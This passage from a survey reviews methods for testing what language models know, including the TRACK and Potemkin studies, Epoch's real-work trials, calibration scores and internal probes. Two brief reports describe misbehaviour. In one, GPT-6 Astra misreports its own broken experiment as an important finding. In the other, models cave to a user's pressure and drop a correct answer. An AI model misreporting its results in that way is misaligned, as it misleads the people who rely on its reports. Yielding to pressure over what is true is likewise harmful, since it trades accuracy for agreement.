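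A right answer can also mislead. A model asked for the capital of the country where the author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born could answer "Stockholm" simply because Pippi and Stockholm often appear in the same texts. Fierro and colleagues describe a check, used by Biran and colleagues in 2024, that excludes questions a model can get right without an essential part of the input, since it must be guessing. This is much like choices-only accuracy, except that the missing part comes from within the question.

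### What changes when a fact changes

If a model learns a new fact, its answers to related questions should change too. Fierro and colleagues note that when researchers edit a model to name a new team for Messi, some also check whether it now gives the right league and country of residence. If the model names the new team but still gives the old league, it has learned little more than a new completion for one sentence.

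TRACK tests this with facts that have changed or that a model gets wrong. It has 1,500 questions, 500 each on chains of facts from Wikidata, programming tasks and mathematics, with about four or five facts per question. The Wikidata questions specify September 2025 as the date, so that "current" has a definite meaning. Feng and colleagues first found out which facts a model lacked, then put the correct versions in the prompt and asked the model to solve the whole problem.

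The corrections helped surprisingly little. Models sometimes did worse with them, and performance fell as the number of corrections rose. In some conditions the prompt also included corrections meant for other questions, so the model had to pick out the relevant ones. In some failures, the model didn't use the new facts. It might read that Keir Starmer is prime minister and still reason about Rishi Sunak's wife. In others, it used the new facts but reasoned badly from them.

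The models were fairly small or old, so current ones may do much better. TRACK's stricter scores can also penalize valid reasoning that leaves out an unnecessary fact. They require a model's reasoning to include every fact on the list, but two model judges that checked the data found only 88% of the facts necessary on average.

It isn't obvious that a model should always accept a correction. In Sokol and colleagues' experiments, models that switched their answer from Madrid to Barcelona when a user pressed them seemed not to have known the capital of Spain very firmly. In TRACK, models fail if they keep their old answers. TRACK's corrections are true, unlike the claim about Barcelona, but a model can't tell that from the prompt. A model that accepts every correction will do well on TRACK and badly in Sokol and colleagues' experiments, and one that resists correction will do the reverse. To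 do well on both, a model would have to weigh how plausible each claim is and where it comes from.

### Potemkin understanding

A single fact such as Lindgren's birthplace has a limited number of consequences worth asking about, but a concept such as the haiku has endless ones, because it is a rule that classifies any poem as a haiku or not. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied whether models that can state such a rule can also apply it.

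Mancoridis and colleagues illustrate the problem with GPT-4o. The model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it gave one that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no. They call this a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

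The theory starts with exams for people. Let X be all the statements and examples that bear on a concept. An interpretation is a function f that labels each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Nobody can check every item, so examiners pick a few. This works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will keep getting haikus wrong in the same way.

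Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions S a keystone if it is a smallest set that satisfies the following condition, where F_h is the set of all interpretations that people actually have:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people had only two ideas of a haiku's syllable pattern, 5-7-5 and 5-8-5. A single 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because anyone who rejected it must have the right idea. But a language model might reject that poem and also accept poems with four lines. No person would hold that combination of views, so an exam written for people would not be designed to detect it.

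A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs from f* elsewhere. Each item on which they differ is a potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models when F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, equals F_h. But F_l only has to be contained in F_h, because models needn't make every human mistake as long as they make no others.

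Exam scores still predict how a model will do on similar exam questions. We need the extra assumption to infer how well it will use the same concepts in other ways, which is usually what people care about.

### What the seven models got wrong

The experiment used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers graded all 224 definitions themselves, accepting 94.2%. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, then gave the models three kinds of task.

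In classification, a model had to say whether an example fitted the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training cutoffs, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For psychology, the researchers took 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to label them. In generation, a model had to produce its own example that met certain constraints, such as a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do). In editing, it had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing section of a haiku.

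The potemkin rate is meant to be the share of these tasks that a model fails after defining the concept correctly. For classification, however, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate, so a potemkin rate of 1 means the model did no better than a coin toss. The table gives both versions.

| Model | Classification, as published | Classification, actual errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
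|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | about 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | about 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | about 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | about 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

Doubling the error rate has a respectable basis in the classical correction for guessing. With two options, the correction estimates the share of answers a model knows as 2A − 1, where A is its accuracy. The share it doesn't know is then 2(1 − A), twice the error rate. So 0.55 is an estimate of how often the models didn't know the answer, with all the weaknesses of that correction. The paper describes it as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, but that percentage is 28%.

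The generation and editing figures need no such adjustment. A model would not write a correct sonnet half the time by chance, and the paper states that only the classification values are scaled. Halving all three columns would therefore understate the failures in generation and editing. Comparing the published 0.55 with 0.40 makes classification look like the hardest task, although it had the fewest errors.

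### Would people do better?

The study's largest gap is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Those examples can show that some of the errors are strange, but not how many of the 40% are. Most people who can define a haiku can easily complete one, but constructing a game with a given set of dominant strategies is much harder, and a student who learned the definition of a dominant strategy the day before might well get it wrong.

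That student is also a problem for the theory. People often memorise definitions they can't apply, as language teachers see when pupils recite the rule for the subjunctive and then break it in their next sentence. If F_h includes such people, a definition isn't a keystone for people either. The experiment would then show that definitions are poor evidence of understanding in anyone, but not whether models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

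Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this. In a further analysis, they counted a model as passing the keystone only if it defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly. Performance on ten more examples improved only modestly. However, if a model had to get all ten right, the standard was severe, because a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it in only 35% of cases.

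The theory also doesn't allow for slips. Each interpretation gives every item one fixed verdict, so a single careless error makes f differ from f*. A person who understands long multiplication but forgets to carry a digit would have potemkin understanding of it. Models also sample their answers, so a model might accept a given poem as a haiku in eight runs out of ten, and it isn't clear what its interpretation of that poem would then be.

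Fierro and colleagues limit their definitions to knowing that something is true and set aside what Gilbert Ryle called knowing how, the ability to do something. A critic who has never written a decent sonnet can still know what one is. GPT-4o's mistake is harder to explain this way, since finding a rhyme takes little skill and the model could identify its failure afterwards.

The results are good evidence that the seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, often couldn't apply concepts they could define. They don't measure how often current models fail, since those can draft a poem, check the rhymes and correct them before answering.

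### Does the model agree with itself?

A model could fail these tasks because it has a slightly wrong but stable idea of the concept, or because it has no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example. They again doubled the share of disagreements, so a score of 1 means no better than chance.

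GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so they contradicted themselves on roughly three in ten of their own examples. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04, or about one contradiction in fifty, yet it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks on the same concepts. Claude failed far fewer of both. Consistency evidently didn't guarantee correctness. Some of R1's failures may have come from the constraints in the tasks rather than the concept, but a stable misunderstanding would produce the same pattern.

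The researchers also built an automatic test that needs no human labels beyond those in an existing benchmark. When a model gets an MMLU question right, they have it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. They also have it write and grade a slightly wrong answer, to check whether it approves of everything. In one example, Claude correctly answered that second cousins share great-grandparents. It then wrote a new question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and answered that the two would be third cousins. That is also correct, because their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents, but Claude graded it as wrong.

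Across nine models, such disagreements occurred in about 31% of self-grades, a scaled rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on potemkins. A model that rejects its own correct answer has misunderstood when grading, and one that rejects its own wrong answer had misunderstood when writing it. The test misses the error when a model accepts its own wrong answer, so the true rate could be higher. The argument is sound as long as every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding, but some could come from an ambiguous question or a "slightly wrong" answer that happened to be right.

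### Tests on real work

A tester can go furthest in this direction by giving a model a job. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, did this with tasks from its own staff. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in October, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no help.

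In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

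One failure resembles a potemkin. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra could surely have explained why an experimenter should rule out faults in the setup before drawing conclusions, so an exam question about experimental method would have given little warning of this mistake. Because nobody asked it for that explanation, the failure isn't strictly a potemkin.

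In November, Epoch published results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported scores on the work tasks of about 82% for Fable and 65% for Astra. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. In research, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

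A 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores illustrates how much a benchmark can leave out, but the cause of the gap is less clear. The sample is small, with a handful of tasks and one attempt at each, and the tasks come from a single employer with its own taste in charts. They also require much besides knowledge, such as persistence and an eye for layout. When Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph after seeing many examples of Epoch's clean style, it may have known the principles of good design but failed to recognize that its graph broke them.

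Tests of this kind also leave out tasks that models already do well. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Leaving out such tasks is sensible in a test meant to find what models can't yet do, but an average of 65% therefore understates how much of Epoch's work they can handle.

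Human results make a model's failures easier to interpret. Epoch also has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, and its 2026 sequel, which models know much less about. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel. Mantell and Stewart give estimates for top human players of 85% in the original and about 95% in the sequel, so the sequel is easier at that setting. The model's higher win rate there therefore doesn't show that it plays better when it knows less about the game. Mancoridis and colleagues' error rates would be much more informative with a similar human comparison.

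### Stable misconceptions and stable shortcuts

Even a model that answers consistently in every wording, and accepts everything that follows from its answer, may not know that answer. The model in the Gettier example believes that Lindgren was born in Stockholm and infers that she was born in Sweden. It will correctly say which continent she was born on, what the country's capital is, and whether she was born in the same country as Zlatan Ibrahimović, because these answers all follow from "Sweden", which is true. Questions about the consequences of a true answer cannot reveal that the model inferred it from a false premise, so the tester has to ask about the premise, in this case by asking which town she was born in.

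Shortcuts also produce consistent answers. The model that relies on Lindgren's surname also gives the right continent and capital, so more questions that name Lindgren would only make the tester more confident in a method that doesn't work.

Developers can also use separate software to make a model's answers more consistent. Fierro and colleagues describe systems with a "belief bank", which stores the model's earlier statements. The software looks for the most consistent set of statements, which it then gives the model as context or uses to choose the answer directly. This can correct errors when most of the related statements are true, but it can make the model more consistently wrong when most are false. The researchers who build these systems therefore measure accuracy separately from consistency.

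## Confidence and internal states as evidence of knowledge

A shortcut can also produce consistent answers, so testers look beyond the answers and measure the model's confidence or examine the computation that produces its answer.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The table shows two hypothetical models that each answer 100 questions.

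| Confidence | Number of answers | Correct, calibrated model | Correct, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 21 |

The overconfident model's confidence is 20 points too high in every row. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. It is 0 for the calibrated model and 20 points for the overconfident one.

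A badly calibrated model can still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Those numbers are misleading if taken literally, but anyone who knew the pattern could spot every error. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers calculate how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This separation score (AUROC in the papers) is 50% if the confidence is uninformative and 100% for the model in the example. The calibrated model in the table scores 71% and the overconfident one 68%, so their confidence is almost equally useful for spotting errors.

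The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the two models in the table score 0.19 and 0.26.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. Confidence in free-form answers is harder to measure because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Sweden" and "She was born in Sweden". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sample many answers, use another model to reduce each one to its meaning, and take the share of the most common meaning as the confidence. If seven out of ten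 answers mean "Sweden", the confidence is 70%.

A tester can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true and measure the probability of the token "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this probability P(True) and tests it on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks. Larger models judged their answers better, and showing them several of their other answers to the same question first also helped. The task was still fairly hard because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

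Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained this way on trivia could partly tell which mathematics and coding questions it could answer, although its probabilities were poorly calibrated. It might only have learned which questions are hard for any model, so the researchers compared two equally capable models with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

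The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. This works with any chatbot, including commercial ones that don't reveal token probabilities. But the number is generated text like any other, and a model may write "95%" mostly because it is a common answer.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. But the more accurate models' confidence was better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Scores on this measure ranged from 52% for Falcon 7B, barely better than chance, to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo.

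Results for newer models depend heavily on the model and on how the tester measures its confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about data tables. The confidence Gemini 2.5 Flash stated in words had a separation score of 81%, but its P(True) scored 51%. The other four models typically stated confidences of 95% to 99%, which separated their right and wrong answers little better than chance. GPT-4o mini's P(True) scored 61%. The paper advises against using either measure to decide when a model should abstain in high-stakes work.

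*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared P(True) with the probability of the answer itself, using a small reasoning model on grade-school science questions. P(True) did better, with a Brier score of 0.36 or 0.37 depending on the prompt, against 0.43 for the answer's probability averaged over its tokens. But always reporting 50% would score 0.25, so neither measure was useful as a literal probability.

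The readings can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model begin to state its confidence, then averages the digits it could write next, weighted by their probabilities. This gave a separation score of 84%, which rose to 88% after training designed to improve calibration.

The broadest recent test of stated confidence is *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which put 200 private four-option questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for facts a model could hardly know, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

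Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score a program would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, because it often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

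ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. That is weak support for their general point that accuracy and calibration differ, since its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it can't show on its own which model is better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6, which they call the best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question.

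On the kiosk questions, models stated about 25% confidence, as they should when guessing, but the better models were right far more often than that. Perhaps some wrong options were less plausible than intended, or the models could infer the most likely colour from what kiosks in Madrid usually look like. The volunteer got only 28% of these questions right.

### Self-assessment on familiar and unfamiliar facts

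Researchers usually don't know which facts a model saw in training. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LUMOS* by using OLMo 2, whose training text is public. They asked three sizes of the model multiple-choice questions based on that text and on events after its release, then had each model judge its own answers. They conclude that models judge their answers reliably on facts from their training text but no better than chance on other facts.

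The results for individual models suggest a less interesting explanation. The last column in the table is calculated from the share of correct answers. The facts come from academic papers in the training text.

| Model and questions | Answers correct | Own answers judged correctly | Score for giving every answer the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, facts from training | 83% | 84% | 83% if always "right" |
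| 32B model, later events | 44% | 55% | 44% if always "right" |
| 7B model, facts from training | 76% | 28% | 24% if always "wrong" |
| 7B model, later events | 34% | 61% | 66% if always "wrong" |

The large model scored 84%, barely more than it would have by approving every answer. The small model seems to have rejected nearly all its answers, so it appeared to judge them well on later events and badly on facts from its training. A separation score would have been more informative because a model can't raise it by giving every answer the same verdict.

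### What later training does to calibration

Models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they only learn to predict text. Earlier studies had found this for single tokens, and Nakkiran and colleagues found it for the meanings of answers, in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They attribute it to how models are trained. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to questions of a certain kind, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, the model could predict the text better by lowering the 70%, so training should push it to do so.

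For this to happen, the model must in effect be able to estimate, before it chooses its first word, how likely it is to answer "Sweden". That is plausible for a short answer but less so when the model reasons first, because its answer then depends on reasoning it has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that chain-of-thought reasoning would break calibration, and it did. They can prove only part of their explanation, but the experiments match it well.

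They also found that calibration was unreliable in models further trained to follow instructions. Part of the reason may be how developers reward models. Reasoning models learn largely from problems on which only a right answer earns a reward, which doesn't encourage a model to spread its probability over several answers when it is unsure. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) cites evidence that such training worsens calibration and makes hallucinations more common. It proposes an extra reward when a model's correct answers to a question agree in meaning and its wrong answers differ, so that agreement becomes a sign that an answer is right.

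Later training seems to distort the information in a model's confidence more than destroy it. Plaut and colleagues concluded this because the chat models' probabilities were too high but still separated right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that adjusting the temperature made their chat models fairly well calibrated on several tests. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, calibration training reduced the expected calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points for a confidence measure based on repeated answers. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still large.

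More reasoning doesn't always make confidence less useful. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to about 0.12 at the two higher ones. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' results. They measured agreement among sampled answers instead of stated confidence, and a model that reasons more may improve its Brier score just by getting more questions right.

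### Why good calibration does not show that an answer is known

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about the birthplaces of people with Swedish surnames, 950 of whom were born in Sweden. It relies only on the surnames and says "Sweden" with 95% confidence every time. The model is perfectly calibrated even though it hasn't recalled any of the birthplaces.

A good separation score doesn't rule this out either. The model might be surer about people whose first name is also Swedish, and these people are probably more likely to have been born in Sweden. Its confidence would then help a user spot errors, even though the model was relying entirely on names.

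Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If the tester adds questions about 1,000 Americans of Swedish descent and the model treats them the same way, it will still be 95% confident but right less than half the time, even though its knowledge of Lindgren has not changed.

Higher confidence would not show that a model knows its answer. In Pritchard's lottery case, Lottie can be more than 99.9% sure that her ticket has lost, and perfectly calibrated, without knowing that it has. Low confidence is more informative, because if a model gives "Sweden" a probability of 10% and happens to say it, the answer was probably a guess. To distinguish a confident recollection from a confident inference, researchers have to look at how the model produced the answer.

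### Sorting recall from shortcuts and guesses

Saynova and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the Lindgren example, developed PRISM, a method for collecting clear examples of each way a model can reach an answer. The method uses three questions to classify a model's completion of a sentence such as "Thomas Ong is a citizen of".

1. Is the completion a fact of the right type, such as a country? If not, PRISM treats it as ordinary text generation.
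2. Is the model confident? The same completion must be among its three most probable ones for at least five paraphrases of the sentence. A completion that appears for only one paraphrase counts as a guess.
3. Could the model have used a shortcut? PRISM looks for cues in the wording, and uses the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact.

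Saynova and colleagues check for three kinds of cue. The answer may overlap with the subject's name, as when a model says that San Salcos is the capital of "Sal". A person's name may suggest a country, which they test by asking the model where the name is common. The rest of the sentence may be enough to suggest the answer, which they test by replacing the name with "he" or "she".

The researchers invented people to get clean examples of shortcuts. GPT-2 XL confidently called the fictional Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan and the fictional Balo Windhair a citizen of Canada. It can't have remembered either fact, so it must have relied on the name or the sentence. For clean examples of recall, the researchers required a correct, confident answer about a subject with more than 1,000 page views and no detected cue. The model's correct answer that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore met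 these conditions.

They then applied the shortcut tests to 1,209 items from CounterFact, a standard dataset. Other researchers had used these items to study how models recall facts because GPT-2 XL completed them correctly. The model probably relied on a shortcut in 510 of them. Of these, 335 had a cue in the sentence, 155 had one in the name, and 20 had both. In one item, someone "professionally plays the sport of ice", which a model can complete with "hockey" whoever the player is.

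The 510 is a rough figure. It may include facts the model remembered, because the tests show only that a shortcut was available. The Lindgren item would fail the name test even if the model knew her whole biography. The tests also miss some shortcuts. Another 193 or so items were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. About 478 items showed no sign of either problem.

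### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's internal states. Researchers use causal tracing to find out which states matter for an answer. They scramble the subject's name to make the original answer less probable. Then they restore one state at a time to its original value and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

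Saynova and colleagues found that which internal states mattered most depended on how the model produced its output. For recalled facts, they were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, as if the model looked up the person there. For guesses and ordinary text, they were in the late layers at the end of the sentence. For shortcuts, no position stood out.

They also blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. This lowered the probability of the answer by about 80% for recalled facts and 40% for guesses, but had little effect on shortcuts. The last result is puzzling because a model needs the name to infer a nationality from it. Saynova and colleagues say that explaining it will take more analysis.

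In an equal mix of recalled answers, shortcuts and guesses, the average still looked like recall, although two thirds of the answers came from shortcuts or guesses. Researchers who study only correct answers could therefore easily conclude that a model recalls all of them.

Saynova and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from the causal tracing results which route a model had taken. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For Llama 2 7B, it recognised 218 of 250 recalled answers but labelled 48 shortcuts and guesses as recall. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise famous names, because the recalled facts all concerned well-known subjects while the shortcuts concerned invented ones. The models are old and small. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, dates from 2019, and the two Llama 2 models date from 2023. A current model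 might well store facts differently, especially one that reasons before it answers.

Still, this kind of analysis comes closest to testing the virtue definition of knowledge, because it can suggest whether a model looked up a fact or got the answer some other way.

### Hidden knowledge

Internal states may also reveal knowledge that a model's answers don't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they collect correct and plausible wrong answers, form every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and calculate

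K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

By this definition, a model knows the answer perfectly if K = 1. The value of K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing an answer, or P(True). Internal scores can use the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than any external score does.

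Their example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
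| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When the score is the model's probability of producing the answer, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ranked pairs. "Volvo Buses" is the least probable answer and adds none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting the probabilities for answer length lowers K to 2/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly and ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as correct. The internal score ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its highest value is below 0.5, so if it were read as a probability, every answer would be more likely wrong than right.

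The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. Gekhman and colleagues gave each model a question with a possible answer, and trained the probe to tell from the resulting states whether the answer was correct. They used about 2,000 training questions, separate from the test questions, and mostly chose ones that the model could answer. For each question, they paired the model's correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature.

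The test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used a model to check them against the answer key. If the correct answer wasn't among the samples, they added it.

The probe ranked answers better than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external K, a relative difference like that between 0.70 and 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so simply asking a model to check an answer can reveal some of the knowledge that its generated answers don't show.

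For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions that also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. These results are less impressive if the model produced few different wrong answers. With only five, a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in six.

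When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. But a developer can't add the correct answer without already having it, so most of this hidden knowledge is hard to use.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The most basic objection is that a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. A model's internal states could differ for right and wrong answers without that difference affecting how it answers. Ranking answers with a probe can't rule this out.

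Changing a model's internal states can test whether the model uses the information a probe finds in them. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) shifted a model's states along the direction in which a probe separates true statements from false ones. If the model uses that information, the shift should change the probability of the correct continuation more than that of a random one. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations for the simplest of the four probes they tested this way and 0.44 for their own. Another probe had nearly as large an effect (0.41) but did poorly on subjects it hadn't been trained on. So a direction that affects a model's answers may still be an unreliable indicator of what the model treats as true.

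Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object to the labels that researchers use to train probes. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for treating it as true or false. A probe trained only on true and false statements has no category for this case. To test the problem, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented places and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models, two-category probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false.

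Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe with a third category, "neither", which did better on these statements and generalised better to new subjects. The probe may partly have learned to recognise odd-looking names, since even someone who had never heard of Bissau would find it more familiar than "Staakess". They agree that researchers need to check whether invented names are a good substitute for real things a model doesn't know.

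This objection applies less to Gekhman and colleagues' method because it compares answers to the same question. A probe that only detected whether the model was unsure could not rank "Volvo" above "BMW". But no value of K clearly indicates "neither known". If a model has no information about a question, its ranking will be roughly random and K will average around 0.5. K can also be 0.5 if the model knows enough to rule out half the wrong answers.

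Because OLMo 2's training data is public, Ye and colleagues could select facts about things that appear in it only once. They report that a probe separated right from wrong answers with 84% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right only 54% of the time. The gap narrowed in larger models. Recognising whether a proposed answer is right is a different task from choosing one, so the 30-point difference does not measure how many facts the model knew but failed to give.

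### Stored facts in frontier models

Outside researchers usually can't see the internal states of the best commercial models, so the probe experiments used small open ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* looked for something similar using only the answers of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the venue of Oasis's first gig, the Boardwalk club.

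To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact. The model then has to complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing part, without reasoning first. If most of its eight answers are right on either task, the fact counts as stored. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it also answers four questions without the passage. For the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, two of these questions ask for the venue and two ask for the band.

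By this measure, the frontier models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models reasoned first, that share fell to 11–12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that didn't seem to be stored. Since the questions need no logical steps, the researchers think reasoning mostly helps a model find the fact, as people sometimes remember a name by thinking of related things.

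Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If the model had an independent 90% chance of success on each task and question, it would appear to have stored 99% of facts and to know 66%, even if nothing was hard to retrieve. The results are surely not independent, which would make this effect smaller.

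The definitions don't explain which facts models failed to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But it recalled only 63% of the obscure facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones.

Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 83% of facts when asked directly (e.g. where Oasis first played) and 74% when asked in reverse (e.g. who first played at the Boardwalk). When the questions came with answer options, the reversed ones were no harder for most models. The researchers conclude that models store the connection in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in reverse. However, options can turn a reversed question into several direct ones, since a model that sees "Oasis" in a list only has to recall where Oasis first played.

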